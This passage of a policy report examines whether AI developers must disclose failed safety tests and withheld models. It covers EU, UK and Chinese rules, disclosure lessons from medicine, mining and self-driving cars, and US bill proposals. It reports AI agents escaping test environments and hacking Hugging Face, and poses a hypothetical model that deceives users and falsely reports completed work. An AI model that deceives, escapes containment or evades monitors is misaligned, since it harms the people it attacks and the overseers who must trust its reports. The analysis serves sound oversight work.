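| Records of tests and key safety decisions | When it asks | Nothing | The office could ask, if the Act covers the model |

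The AI Office could still learn of the failed model from a report on another model. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and describe the versions that are on the market "and/or used". The failed model therefore belongs in a report if engineers are using it and it counts as a version of a marketed model. Signatories must also update a report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a near miss with a similar model. A developer that finds deception in a new model and suspects the same fault in one already on the market may have to tell the AI Office, even if the new model never launches.

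The last row of the table may matter most. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to cancel a launch over a test result is surely one of these, but officials will see it only if they know enough to ask. The Code's main retention period is ten years from the date a model goes on the market, so it does little to preserve records of a model that never gets there.

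The public might not see any of this. Companies publish only summaries and may remove anything commercially sensitive. The Commission must keep confidential what it learns from supervision.

### Powers and questions

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

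The AI Office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel where people who work with a provider can report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The tester in the hypothetical could use it to report that colleagues were using the failed model without a proper risk assessment. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, so it would have help judging the evidence.

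CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the European Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on "technical compliance dialogues" and expects to use formal powers when those fall short. The Commission also encourages developers to keep informal contact with it while training a model. A developer might well mention a cancelled launch in these talks, but the public would not hear about it.

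The hacks of summer 2026 tested this approach. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed it of their incidents before making them public. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The official did not say whether the companies met that deadline. Still, the European rules at least explicitly cover serious cybersecurity breaches, whereas California's emergency office had concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was not serious enough for a mandatory report.

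In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies despite the earlier briefings. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

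On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which may affect when the proceedings open.

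### The research exemption

The companies may have a good defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. On a strict reading, the Act therefore does not cover an unreleased model that breaks out of a test, however much damage it does. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope for this reason.

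A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's view makes sense as policy, because a break-in harms the victim equally whether or not the model that carried it out is on the market, but the text of the Act gives it less support. Under an exception in Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions stays within the Act, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to test their models in closed environments, so a court might hesitate to treat an accident as real-world testing.

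The Commission has a simpler argument for any model that was already on sale, since the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale. The Act would be hardest to apply to the unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. The attack happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the Commission may need to show that the companies' safeguards were still inadequate in August.

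Even a complete victory for the Commission would change little for the developer in the hypothetical. Its model deceived users in a test and was never released outside the company, so by the official's own account the rules would not apply to that test. They could apply to the engineers' daily use of the model, because writing code for a commercial product isn't testing the model. A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers only models developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research, and the developer built this one to sell. If the AI Office ever wants to examine a cancelled model, its best route is through the company's later use of it.

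### The United Kingdom

British law would not require the developer to tell anyone. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models with developers' consent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model or stop a launch. As with the voluntary American tests, a developer that cancelled early would have no reason to contact it.

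If the institute had already tested the model, its staff might know more about the deception than any other outsider. They would also know what the developer had planned and could ask why it had not launched the model. But they could not force the developer to answer or to stop its engineers from using the model.

The institute has tested many models before their release, but it has usually published the results afterwards:

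- In May 2024 it reported on five models under colour names, without identifying them. All five were already available to the public.
- Late that year it published the joint reports with its American counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, within about a month of each model's launch.
- In December 2025 it described trends across more than 30 models, mostly without linking results to particular products.
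- In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

The institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview comes closest to a report on a withheld model. But Anthropic had already announced the restricted release, so the institute added independent evidence about a public decision. The institute does not appear to have ever revealed a model that its developer had kept secret.

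The institute publishes its own reports, and developers can include its findings in their system cards, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The government has published general memoranda of understanding with several developers, but not the detailed terms on which the institute gets access to unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer could veto a report. A developer may not need a formal veto, because the institute depends on its goodwill for future tests and so has a strong reason not to embarrass it.

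The public does not seem to have learned through the institute of any launch stopped by a failed test. Strictly speaking, its tests have no pass mark, because it does not certify models as safe. It does publish unflattering results, such as its finding in May 2024 that every model whose safeguards it tested was highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round them. Those results were valuable, but they covered weaknesses in products people could already use, not products that weaknesses had kept off the market.

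Anyone can instead use freedom of information law to ask the department for documents the institute holds. The department can refuse if a company supplied the information in confidence or if disclosure would harm the company's commercial interests. Test results for an unreleased model would usually meet both conditions.

### China

China requires more before a launch than the EU or Britain, but mainly for services the public can use. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The developer applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office examines the service and passes the application to the national office. The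 filing works as a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch such a service without it, though it is not formally called one.

China's assessment has numerical pass marks, which neither the EU nor Britain has. The technical requirements issued by the regulator's standards committee in 2024 say that a developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. In a sample of its other answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.

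Those tests mostly cover content. The first group of risks is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights. The 2024 document urged developers to be careful with AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, but it included no test for either. The model in the hypothetical could therefore pass the assessment despite its fault.

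A developer that cancelled its launch would not have to take the assessment, because the measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If the developer had already applied, officials would have its test results and probably access to the model, and would see it withdraw. If it had not applied, they might know nothing about the cancelled launch.

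The public would not find out in either case. The regulator has published lists of successful filings since April 2024, and counted 302 services by the end of that year. An entry gives little more than the name of the service, the company, its location and the filing details. The lists leave out refused and withdrawn applications. Under the rules on algorithm filings, to which the measures refer, officials also publish the filings they accept, but if an application is incomplete, they give their reasons only to the applicant.

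Observers can sometimes infer a delay when a company announces a product before releasing it. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, after China's interim measures on generative AI had taken effect and officials had cleared the product. Outsiders could not tell how much of those five months Baidu spent improving the chatbot, how much it spent waiting for officials, or whether officials had asked for changes.

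## What mandatory disclosure achieved in medicine, mining and self-driving cars

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Drug makers, mine owners, hospitals and self-driving car companies have had to disclose embarrassing facts for much longer, and researchers have studied how they responded. One disclosure rule seems to have prevented injuries, and another probably harmed the sickest patients.

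### Refusals that drug companies kept quiet

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it cannot approve a new drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing its reasons. The drug stays off the market, much like a cancelled AI model. For decades the FDA kept the letters for unapproved drugs confidential, so the company decided what patients and investors heard.

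FDA researchers could read both the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs and the companies' press releases about them. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They split every letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these into 64 narrow topics, and checked which of the agency's statements the company had included in its press release.

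For 24 of the 61 letters, companies disclosed none of the FDA's reasons in a press release. They issued no release for 11 letters (18%), and the releases for another 13 matched none of the agency's statements. Altogether, the press releases included 93 of the FDA's 687 statements (14%). Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

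In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a drug-law blog, Karst and Torrente (2015) object that the researchers counted the FDA's reasons without asking how many were material to investors. They add that seven companies disclosed more in securities filings than in press releases, and that the researchers worked for an agency that had long wanted to publish the letters.

These are fair criticisms of the 14% figure, since some of the 687 statements were surely minor, but they are a weaker excuse for the silence about deaths. The FDA also asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and companies did not announce 13 of those requests, although a new trial can take years and most investors would want to know about it. Materiality is the wrong test for patients anyway, for the same reason it is the wrong test for people an AI model might harm.

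Companies disclose even less about refusals that nobody is expecting. The FDA can refuse an application without a full review if it is too incomplete or flawed. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 5% of the reasons. Companies issued a press release for 82% of the letters that Lurie and colleagues studied. The difference is probably because investors usually know roughly when the FDA will finish a full review, so they can infer a refusal if the company says nothing on that date. AI developers also find it easier to stay silent about models that nobody is expecting.

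A company can also withdraw before the regulator refuses. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new drug substances that the regulator, Health Canada, considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Fifteen did not get approval, but Health Canada turned down only two submissions. In 11 cases the company withdrew after Health Canada found data deficiencies that would have prevented approval. A rule that required companies to disclose only refusals would not have covered those 11. An AI developer could avoid a similar rule by cancelling a launch before its safety committee voted.

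The parallel with AI has a more basic limit, because a refusal letter depends on someone outside the company examining the evidence and writing down what is wrong with it. Except in China, no regulator has to approve an AI model before its launch, so only people at OpenAI could have written such a letter about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What changed when the FDA published the letters

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. All of them concerned products that the agency later approved, and it had already published most of them elsewhere (Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA went further that September, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them.

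Publication has been intermittent since then. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing its rejection letters, or at least to warn companies and give them 10 days to object. The agency paused publication that month but did not confirm the pause until July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later it posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech reported. On 2 October the agency put the letters at the top of its new transparency plan, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

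FDA regulations treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential, and Elizabeth Jungman, a former chief of staff at the agency, thinks publishing some of the rejection letters is unlawful, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The FDA has proposed a new rule and asked Congress for explicit authority.

Disclosure also costs money. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner recalls that Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, gave up on publishing the letters because removing trade secrets from them would take too many staff. Any agency that published AI test results would face the same redaction work, with material that is harder to judge. For example, a sentence about how a model got round its monitors could be a useful warning or a set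 of instructions.

The evidence on whether companies changed their behaviour is thin but mostly encouraging. Analysts said that publishing the FDA's refusal letters had changed how companies communicate refusals, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen thought publication gave inexperienced managers "some guardrails". Lawyers also changed their advice. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) tells drug companies to assume that investors will read the letter itself, and warns that just announcing that it has arrived may no longer be enough.

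An analyst's impression and a law firm's memo don't establish that companies now tell the truth more often. The obvious test would be to repeat the comparison by Lurie and colleagues with companies that expected the FDA to publish their letters. Nobody appears to have done this yet. The pauses in the policy might help, because researchers could compare what companies announced during them with what they announced while the policy was running.

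According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*, the company behind the petition surveyed other drug makers' disclosures and found that many had never acknowledged the letters the FDA released, and some had not even announced that they had applied. The company's lawyers offered this as proof that the FDA was exposing confidential business information, but it shows equally well that companies hide rejections when they don't have to disclose them. That makes it some of the best evidence for the policy the petition opposes.

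Publication also lets a company respond. When the FDA released its letter to Capricor Therapeutics about a treatment for muscular dystrophy, Capricor complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misread its data. Whether or not Capricor is right, outsiders could compare two accounts of the same evidence. Only OpenAI has given an account of why GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Clinical trials: a strong duty, weakly enforced

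Drug companies and universities used to publish many of their successful trials and leave others unpublished. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results. The standard deadline for posting is one year after completion, according to *Tyrosine kinase inhibitors for chronic myeloid leukemia*, a 2026 survey of cancer trials.

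In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm with bad news can hide it by staying silent, because outsiders cannot tell that firm apart from firms with no news. Trial registration prevents this because sponsors register a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out, so everyone can later see that the trial took place and that its result is overdue.

Sponsors still often missed the deadline. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late results were included. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ people to deal with regulators.

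The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Until then, sponsors that posted their results on time did so out of conscience, habit or concern for their reputations.

Newer figures are patchy and no better. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, published in 2026, repeats an estimate that about 60% of covered trials miss the deadline. It found results for 572 of 1,863 trials of antibody drugs in children, but some of those trials were unfinished or outside American law, so this is not a compliance rate. Among the trials the paper classed as subject to the disclosure rule, only 28 had posted the consent form, which tells patients about the risks.

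*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites earlier research in which sponsors left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely, so that no results seemed to be due. An AI developer could do something similar even more easily. If a law required an explanation for every cancelled model, developers would report most cancellations as postponements.

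Even so, sponsors eventually reported nearly two-thirds of the trials that DeVito and colleagues checked, and the registry identifies the rest by trial and sponsor. The Oxford group publishes a list of such unreported trials online. Nobody could compile a similar list for withdrawn AI models. The EU's notification rule works a little like registration, but it includes no later duty to report what became of the model.

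### Mine safety: old facts in a new place

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a bill about banks. Companies that own American mines and file reports with the SEC must now list each mine's serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also file a Form 8-K.

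All of this information was already public. The federal mine safety agency had published inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours. But the site listed mines individually, often under the name of an obscure subsidiary, so an investor who wanted a whole company's record had to work out which mines it owned and combine their results.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, asked whether moving public facts into financial reports made mines safer. They compared the change after 2010 at mines whose owners file with the SEC with the change at other mines, because the disaster had made everyone more careful. Both groups faced the same inspectors, safety laws and public anger, but only the SEC filers had to follow the new rule. The data ran from 2002 to 2013 and,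 for citations, covered 2,726 mines with SEC-filing owners and 23,533 others.

| Outcome | Change at affected mines, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | Down 11% |
| Injuries causing at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death | Down 13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Down about 7% |

The affected mines averaged about 1.45 of these injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a 13% fall means roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 530 workers. The lost output raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, which suggests that the mines slowed down to work more safely.

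Christensen and colleagues offer good evidence against the main worry about this design, that public anger may have hit large listed companies harder than private ones. When Congress tightened safety rules for all mines after another mining disaster in 2006, the two groups responded alike. They diverged only after the disclosure rule, which treated them differently. Minor citations also fell, which suggests that inspectors did not go easier on companies by recording serious violations as minor ones once serious citations had to appear in financial reports.

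The reason the rule worked is less certain. One explanation is that investors punished unsafe companies. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after it reported an imminent danger, and by about 2% the first time it filed such a report. Before the rule, when these warnings appeared only on the agency's website, share prices hardly moved. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in these companies, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly.

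The price evidence is weaker than the safety evidence because it rests on about 200 filings from a minority of the companies, and most of the effects are barely statistically significant. Embarrassment may have mattered as much as money. Senior executives have to certify their company's financial reports, so after 2010 they were signing a list of dangerous mines every three months.

The rule's most useful feature for AI is that it has no materiality threshold. Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate, has to report the safety record of its mines even though they are a tiny part of its business. A similar rule for AI would require Alphabet to report a failed Gemini model even if the failure did not affect its profits, but it would not cover developers that stayed private.

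The inspections behind mine safety disclosures would be harder to copy for AI than the filing requirement. Federal officials inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, so owners cannot reduce their citations by declining to look for hazards. In other fields, a duty to publish can discourage testing because companies that don't look for problems have fewer to report. If an AI company described its own tests in a filing, investors would learn much less than they do from a mine owner's filing.

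### Heart surgery: better scores, sicker patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards that November. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Death rates among bypass patients then fell, and several studies credited the report cards.

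Surgeons can also lower their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients, which can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 1% of them die if they have the operation. The other 20 are very ill, and 10% of them die with the operation and 20% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average, and the published death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the published rate falls to 1%, but an average of 4.8 of the original 100 patients die.

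Adjusting for illness does not fully remove this temptation, because statisticians can adjust only for what hospital records contain, and a surgeon who has met the patient knows more. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by studying heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can choose their bypass patients but not who has a heart attack. They followed about 1.8 million people, nearly all the elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, who went to hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994. They then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

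Surgeons in the two states began operating on healthier bypass patients, relative to those elsewhere. Hospital spending on these patients in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by 4% to 5%. Surgeons did more operations, but all the additional ones were on patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Those patients benefited slightly. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also increased, as did deaths in one version of the analysis.

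The report cards did some good, because very ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years, and its authors caution that the long-run effects could be positive as hospitals improve or poor surgeons stop operating. But they concluded that publication had left patients worse off over the period they measured.

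The researchers also repeated the older method, looking only at people who had bypass surgery. Like earlier studies, they then found that deaths fell by about one percentage point. The same hospitals in the same years looked better or worse depending on whether the count included the patients they had turned away.

System cards leave out most withheld models, so judging AI safety from them is like judging heart care only by the patients who had surgery. Ranking developers by their published results could make this worse by rewarding those that pick easy tests. A fuller record would count every model above a certain size from the day its training began and report what happened to each, much as a fuller study of heart care would count every heart attack.

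### Self-driving cars: one word, many meanings

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report "disengagements". A disengagement occurs when the technology fails and the car leaves autonomous mode, or when the driver has to take over for safety. Each company reports its disengagements and miles driven every year, and the state publishes the reports. Journalists have used the ratio of disengagements to miles driven to rank the companies.

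Deciding when safety required the driver to take over is difficult. In its first report, Google, whose project later became Waymo, said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. For doubtful cases, it used a simulator to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. The method is sensible, but a company with a different simulator, or none, would get a different total from identical driving.

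The rankings soon became hard to believe. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019. This put it ahead of Waymo, which reported one every 13,219 miles after driving about 13 times as far. Baidu's cars may have improved a great deal or driven on easier roads, or its staff may have interpreted the definition of a disengagement differently. The reports do not contain enough detail to tell. Tesla mostly avoided reporting by classifying its system as driver assistance, which the rule does not cover.

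The measure also penalised caution, because a safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble adds to the company's total, while one who waits may not. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements are a poor guide to whether a car is ready for the public. He had an interest in the matter, but few experts disagreed. In 2025 the state proposed to replace the reports with more specific ones on system failures.

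Crash reporting has worked better, because a company can't as easily claim that a crash falls outside the rules, and a crash usually has a witness. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits within about three weeks, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million. Its owner, General Motors, could easily afford the fine, but Cruise could not run a robotaxi business in California without the permits.

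AI companies already publish figures that resemble disengagement counts. OpenAI, for example, has compared how often its monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's own staff decide what counts as serious. The comparison may be valid for two OpenAI models that faced the same monitors, but it would not be meaningful to compare either figure with one from Anthropic, and a developer with a more sensitive monitor would appear to have a worse model.

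### When disclosure worked

The more successful rules differ from the others in four ways. They specify an event that a company cannot easily dispute, and they produce a measure that outsiders can compare. Someone who receives the information can act on it, and a company is worse off staying silent than disclosing.

| Rule | Event | Comparable measure | Audience able to act | Cost of silence | Result |
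|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA letters, since 2025 | The FDA declines to approve a drug | No score, but the same agency writes every letter | Investors, doctors, patients | High while the FDA publishes the letter anyway | Reportedly franker companies, not yet measured |
| Trial results | A trial ends, though the sponsor updates its status | Partly | Doctors, researchers, the FDA | Large fines that the government hardly used | 41% on time |
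| Mine safety | An inspector issues a citation or order | Yes | Investors, executives | Liability under securities law | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Heart surgery | A patient dies after surgery | Yes, with imperfect adjustment | Patients, doctors, insurers | Hospitals could not opt out | Worse outcomes for sicker patients |
| Disengagements | A driver takes over for safety, in the company's judgement | No | Regulators, in principle | Possible loss of a permit, but definitions were easy to stretch | Rankings that meant little |

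Five cases are a small sample, and researchers tend to study rules that are famous for succeeding or failing. Someone who picked other industries might get a slightly different list. The mining result also depends mainly on one study, though a careful one.

The heart surgery report cards met all four conditions reasonably well, yet they did harm because surgeons took them seriously. The conditions make disclosure powerful, but they don't ensure that companies respond in the way the public wants. That seems to require a fifth condition, that the people being measured must not control what goes into the figures. Surgeons could influence their figures by choosing their patients, whereas mine owners could not choose which mines the inspectors visited.

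A cancelled AI launch currently meets none of the five conditions very well. The developer decides whether a launch was ever planned, so it also decides whether there is a cancellation to report. No two developers run the same tests with the same pass marks. Customers and investors can act on what they hear, but the people most at risk may not be either. A developer usually faces no penalty for keeping a cancellation quiet.

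The event that triggers disclosure is probably the place to start, because the other conditions depend on it. Developers could avoid calling a launch "cancelled" as easily as sponsors of clinical trials avoided calling a trial "completed". The start of a large training run is much harder to deny because it uses vast computing power, which California and the EU already use to decide which models their laws cover. If developers had to register each run and later report what became of the model, they would have to explain why a model was never launched, even if they had never announced it.

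## Proposals for mandatory reporting of findings before release

None of the leading proposals in Washington expressly requires a developer to announce a cancelled launch. But several would make a cancellation harder to hide from the government, because they cover models that a developer tests or uses internally as well as those it sells. The most important are a bill in the House of Representatives, a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, and a plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026.

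### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House in July 2026. It borrows heavily from California's SB 53, including its threshold of 10^26 computing operations and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would administer it.

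A developer's duties would depend on its size. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a transparency report when they release it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it, and send the under secretary a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. "Very large" developers are those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, which almost certainly includes OpenAI and Google. They would also need a licensed outside assessor.

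Suppose the developer from the earlier hypothetical is very large. It finds that its model deceives users, quietly cancels the launch, and lets its engineers keep using the model. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. It would not have to report an incident either, because the bill keeps California's wording on deception, which covers only a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, would probably count as an incident, because the bill drops California's condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury.

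The FRONTIER Act's summary of internal use is slightly more promising than California's, which covers only the assessments a developer has chosen to make. The Act requires "a summary of an assessment" every three months, which a court could read as a duty to carry out an assessment. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these summaries. A developer that sent one 90 days late could owe up to $90 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. However, the summary could describe how engineers use the model without mentioning that the company had once planned to sell it.

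Outside assessors are the people most likely to discover the cancellation. They could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and they would have to cover internal use. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, assessors would have seven days to report it. But their subject is catastrophic risk, so they could leave out a model that exaggerated its progress on coding tasks if they thought it was merely a bad product.

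One bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent assessors, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. The secretary would have to publish final suspension orders, but the public might not learn about a model that a company stopped itself.

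One provision could leave the public knowing less than it does now. It would let a developer delay publishing its transparency report on a model that it supplies under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the under secretary. If the developer never released the model more widely, it might never have to publish the report. A programme like Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, could perhaps qualify if the partners agreed to secrecy.

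The definition of a large developer has a more serious gap. A company must have both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. One that spent $3 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not qualify, so it would owe no framework, audit or internal-use summary. That company is the most likely to have a dangerous model that no outsider has seen. Anthropic proposed a better test in June. It would cover any developer of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

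The House has not voted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs of such majorities for narrower measures, including mandatory incident reporting to Congress, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A short requirement to report withheld models might fit into such a measure more easily than a full licensing system would.

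### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Outside evaluators would examine each developer periodically. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" (one of the few kinds of catastrophe listed in the draft) would have 72 hours to tell the department.

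The draft does not appear to treat withheld models differently. Evaluators might come across one, but the 72-hour reporting duty would apply only if the model posed a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that falsely reports that it has finished its work falls far below that threshold.

Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but objected to this arrangement, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But he preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access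 to information, which matters most for finding a cancelled model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That experience gives Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved, though it also has a commercial reason.

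Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to narrow the override of state law and said Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The draft already let a court halt a model's internal use and required a report when a model escaped containment and got into outside systems. None of the four main criticisms Cimino addressed was about models that a developer tests and then withholds. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text.

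### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan of 30 November goes further than the company's draft, though it is an outline rather than a bill. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists its five rules:

- Developers must assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models.
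- Evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government may block a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards.

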